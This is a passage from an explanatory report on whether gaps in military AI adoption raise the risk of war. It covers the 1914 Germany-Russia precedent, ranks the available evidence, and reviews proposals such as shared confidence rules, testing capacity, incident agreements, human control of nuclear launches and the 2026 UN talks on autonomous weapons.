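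The sources are also imperfect. Jagow wrote down his conversation with Moltke only after the war, when he had reason to blame the generals. The July 1914 entries in Riezler's diary survive on loose sheets, which he may have rewritten later.

The timing raises two more problems for a simple preventive-war explanation. Moltke had wanted an early war since at least 1912, yet Germany restrained Austria-Hungary during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. His fear did not lead to war until there was a crisis in which other German leaders were prepared to take the risk. Russia, if it was gaining strength relative to Germany, should have wanted to wait. It could have let Serbia down in 1914 and returned much stronger in 1917. A shift in power between Germany and Russia therefore cannot explain why both were willing to fight. *Better Now Than Later* (Snyder, 2014) examines why so many governments seemed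 to prefer fighting in 1914.

The expected gap seems to have made German leaders more willing to risk war, but it probably would not have started one by itself. They were judging Russia's programme by its budget, target date and plan, which is the kind of evidence governments now have about AI. Russia had barely begun the programme when the war started, and nobody can know whether it would have finished on time. Its army was still weak enough to lose badly at Tannenberg that August. But Moltke was worried about how strong it would be by 1917, so its weakness in 1914 gave him a reason to fight sooner.

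The comparison with AI has limits. German leaders could count the soldiers and railway lines that Russia planned to add, and expected that within three years these would change the outcome of a war. Few officials can say anything so definite about a rival's software. Leaders in 1914 also did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

### Ranking the evidence

This table ranks the evidence by how directly it bears on whether an adoption gap makes war or escalation more likely. Evidence ranks higher if the two sides differed in something like AI adoption, or in what they knew about it, and if people made the decisions.

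| Rank | Evidence | What differed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSIS game | What players knew about the rival's AI | 29 players, and no side known to be ahead |
| 2 | RAND game | How each side used people and machines | One run |
| 3 | Game by Schneider and colleagues | Access to the enemy's network and weakness in one's own | Cyber weapons, not AI |
| 4 | Germany and Russia, 1914 | Expected growth in military strength | One disputed case, before nuclear weapons |
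| 5 | Surveys by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Whether AI or people did the work | Opinions about a written story |
| 6 | Hoover Institution game of 2025 | No known gap in AI | Scripted accident |
| 7 | Arms-race statistics | Whether states were building up their forces | Rivalry may cause both races and wars |
| 8 | Language-model games | Models, deadlines and instructions | No people deciding |

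The 1914 case could reasonably rank higher, because it is the only one in which real leaders faced a real gap and risked losing a war. The arms-race statistics cover far more cases than anything else in the table, but they rank low because they hardly measure adoption.

A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could tell each player that their side was ahead, level or behind in AI, and present that estimate as either firm or doubtful, which makes six groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) between any two groups, they would need about 64 people in each. That is 384 people in all, fewer than the 580 Schneider and colleagues recruited.

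## What could lower the risk while armed forces keep adopting AI?

Armed forces are adopting AI without waiting for better experiments, so most proposals for reducing the danger assume that adoption will continue. A force can carry out some of these proposals alone, but others need a rival's agreement, which is much harder to get.

### Shared rules for acting on AI outputs

Allies with the same software may act on its output differently, as mismatched procedures in NATO already show. Kreps wants armed services and their allies to agree on common rules based on three levels of confidence. Units could act immediately on a high-confidence identification, a medium-confidence one would need human review, and staff would collect more information on a low-confidence one. The rules would also cover how units should adapt when the enemy is jamming them.

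Because the same score can mean different error rates in different software, allies would have to define the confidence levels by performance on a shared test, so that "high confidence" means the software was wrong no more than 5 percent of the time. To measure an error rate of about 5 percent to within two percentage points, they would need roughly 460 detections whose true identity they know. They would need another 460 for each condition that changes the error rate, such as night or smoke. Once the images exist, testing a new model on them would take little work, but the allies would need new images if the enemy changed its camouflage.

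A force that acted immediately on high confidence scores would still act on mistakes that the AI had scored highly, so it could limit immediate action to places where it knows there are no civilians.

### Logs and identical data

Kreps proposes keeping records of every AI-assisted recommendation, which would help investigators find out after a bad strike whether the software or the staff made the mistake. In the Minab school case, such records could show whether Maven proposed the target, what warnings it displayed and who overrode them.

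Logs can also reveal careless review. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers reject only 20. They must have accepted at least 30 wrong ones. But somebody has to find out later which recommendations were wrong, and in a war that can take months.

Exercises avoid this problem because the organisers know the right answers. If they feed identical data to several allied units, as Kreps suggests, they can see which units fire, which wait and which miss planted errors. Units may still behave differently in combat.

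Logs create a security risk, since an enemy who steals them learns what evidence triggers a strike. They also don't cover tools that soldiers use unofficially. Kreps would therefore give units approved tools for common jobs and have them report any unofficial use that continues. Soldiers will probably report such use only if their commanders don't punish it.

### Testing capacity that grows with purchases

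A force that buys AI faster than it can test it will field systems with faults that nobody has looked for. One remedy is to include funding for testing in each purchase. Suppose the Pentagon receives 24 new models a year and uses each for ten different jobs. Testing each model for each job would take 240 evaluations a year. If a team finishes one evaluation a month, the department would need 20 teams.

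The Pentagon has instead cut staff at its independent testing office. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that public statements about the importance of testing carry more weight when a government invests heavily in it. Rivals that see the United States cutting testers may have less reason to believe that it tests carefully, and therefore less reason to test carefully themselves.

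The usual objection to all these measures is that they slow adoption. Kreps says they would not, but that is probably too optimistic. CNAS accepts that rigorous testing takes time and that the delay does more harm in a war.

Testing a tool before delivery can increase its use despite the delay, because crews bypass tools they do not trust. Suppose a force delivers an untested tool immediately and 40 percent of crews use it. Over two years, average use would be 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 months per crew. If three months of testing raised the share to 80 percent, the average would be 0.8 × 21 = 16.8 months. Testing would still increase average use if it raised the share only to 46 percent. In a four-month war that began when testing did, however, the untested tool would get twice as much use. The evidence that test results change crews' minds is mostly anecdotal, like the story of the warship captain who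 put off an update.

### An autonomous incidents agreement

A **confidence-building measure** is an agreed step, such as notification or dialogue, that lowers the chance of accidental conflict. Unlike most arms control, it does not have to limit weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Nuclear arms control is also struggling. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

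The most developed proposal copies a Cold War agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces harassed each other at sea, and some of their ships collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks on passing ships, and set up yearly meetings for the two navies to discuss complaints. Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

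CNAS proposed an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft, and Horowitz supports the idea. It would address the risk that a drone does something its owner did not intend and the other side assumes somebody ordered it. States would tell each other about autonomous systems they might send into disputed areas, agree on how those systems should behave near other forces, and set up a hotline. Anyone nearby could check whether a drone keeps its distance without seeing its code.

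The ideal rule is one that no state gains by breaking. CNAS suggests that a state could declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this, only a mistake could start a fight.

Mistakes would still happen. Suppose 20 pairs of autonomous ships meet each day, and each ship has a 1 in 10,000 chance per meeting of wrongly concluding that it is under fire. With 20 × 2 × 365 = 14,600 chances a year, there would be about 1.5 false alarms a year on average. Each time, the mistaken ship would fire, the other would shoot back, as the rule allows, and officers would need the hotline to stop the fight.

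The main objection to such agreements is that they may change little. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, and CNAS notes that incidents continued. A state that wants a rival's ships to stay away may find dangerous encounters useful. Horowitz adds that it is hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident.

Confidence-building measures on military AI have drawn some interest in China. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for them and cited the 1972 agreement. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*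 (2026) reports. The channel lets officials contact each other about incidents, but it does not set rules for how close drones may fly.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

The agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 to keep a person in control of nuclear launches addresses the danger of another false alarm like the one in 1983, with no Petrov to question it. Horowitz suggests that more states could make the same commitment. They could still use AI to look for missiles in sensor data, but not to launch their own automatically. He notes that France and Britain have made statements similar to the American and Chinese ones, but he does not list Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system.

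Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding would apparently require little change from the United States, because people already approve the strikes that Maven proposes.

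States that fear a surprise attack are the most tempted to automate their nuclear forces, so they have the most reason to refuse a pledge to keep humans in control. Even a state that keeps the pledge may gain little from it if an officer with two minutes to decide simply confirms the machine's recommendation. Horowitz therefore also wants operators to learn the limits of the algorithms they use.

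### Limits on attacking warning and decision networks

Rivals could promise not to interfere with each other's warning satellites or command links, including through cyberattacks, because an attack on these networks can look like the start of a nuclear war.

One precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other if they saw signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Later treaties, including New START, banned interference with the satellites and other sensors that each side used to check compliance. That protection ended when New START expired. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), James Acton and colleagues proposed that states keep their spacecraft a minimum distance from each other's high-altitude satellites.

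In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, secret access to the enemy's nuclear network made teams more dangerous, which gives some support to such limits. The teams also valued that access, which suggests why states might cheat. If the satellites that carry nuclear communications also serve conventional forces, a weaker state that accepted the limits would give up one of its best targets. The stronger state could make the limits easier to keep by moving its nuclear communications to separate networks, but that would cost money and show the enemy which networks matter most.

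### Automatic halts

Some fights between machines could end before anyone uses a hotline. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre compared this danger to "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to stop them. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7 percent fall in the main share index stops all trading for 15 minutes.

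A military version might make drones stop firing after a set number of shots until a person renews their authority to fire. Suppose 100 armed drones can each fire every ten seconds, and a person takes two minutes to respond. A false alarm could lead to 1,200 shots in that time with no limit, or ten with a limit of ten shots for the whole group.

If the attack is real, though, those drones are almost useless for two minutes. Scharre points out that an exchange can stop everyone from trading, but nobody can make all sides in a war stop fighting. An enemy might even provoke a halt and then attack. Forces could reduce the risk by exempting missile defences, which have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. Automatic halts are still only an idea, and a force is more likely to adopt them unilaterally during a tense peace than to keep them once a war has started.

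### The verification problem

A government can promise that its drones will halt, or that it has tested them properly, but a rival will want proof. Evidence detailed enough to reassure the rival may also show it how to defeat the system. Suppose a state shows that its target-recognition software is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent of the time in smoke. The rival learns that the state tests its software honestly, but also that smoke generators would make the software far less accurate.

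Inspecting the software directly would reveal even more, and might not settle the question. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A state could also replace the software after the inspectors leave. It could ease suspicion that it had done so by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the software file and changes if the file is altered. Inspectors could later confirm that a file was the same one they had seen, but they would still have to check that the drones were running it.

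CNAS suggests a compromise in which states describe how they test military AI without revealing what it can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other states to carry them out but not publishing its own. The drawback is that a rival could learn to test better and end up with more reliable weapons. In a tense peace, that may be less dangerous than an accident, but in a war a state would rather its enemy's weapons failed.

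Rules about behaviour are easier to check. If a rival's drones obey the rules in 300 independent encounters, observers can be about 95 percent confident that the drones break them in less than 1 percent of encounters. But the drones may have a different mode for war, which observers would not see until a war began.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

Multilateral agreements mostly avoid the verification problem by asking states for commitments without requiring proof of compliance. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by Horowitz's count, 60 countries have endorsed it. They commit to testing their systems, training staff to avoid automation bias and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not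 endorsed it.

A norm on testing military AI gives officials who want more testing something to cite when they argue with their superiors. But CNAS warned in 2021 that a state can undermine such norms by acting against them, and the United States has since cut its testing staff.

Support for a separate series of summits on responsible military AI has fallen. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that the United States and China endorsed. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, only about 35 states backed the "Pathways to Action" document, and neither the United States nor China did. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which summarises an article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, links the decline partly to doubts about alliances, especially within NATO. It suggests that the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have led the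 summits, could take over some of the work. These three countries could agree with other allies on thresholds and tests, although they cannot restrain the United States or China.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The main attempt to write binding rules is taking place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Before a conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

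Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European Union diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. They did not name China, which has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But China's definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started, so a ban on its terms would affect few real weapons.

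*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. Government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding.

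Nations at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to hold more talks, which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called a "significant achievement" (ABC News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and ICRC (2026) again called for such rules. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out decision-support systems such as Maven.

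Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to negotiate it in another forum where Russia and the United States have no veto. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this in 1997 and 2008. Many countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty because they think they may need mines to defend themselves.
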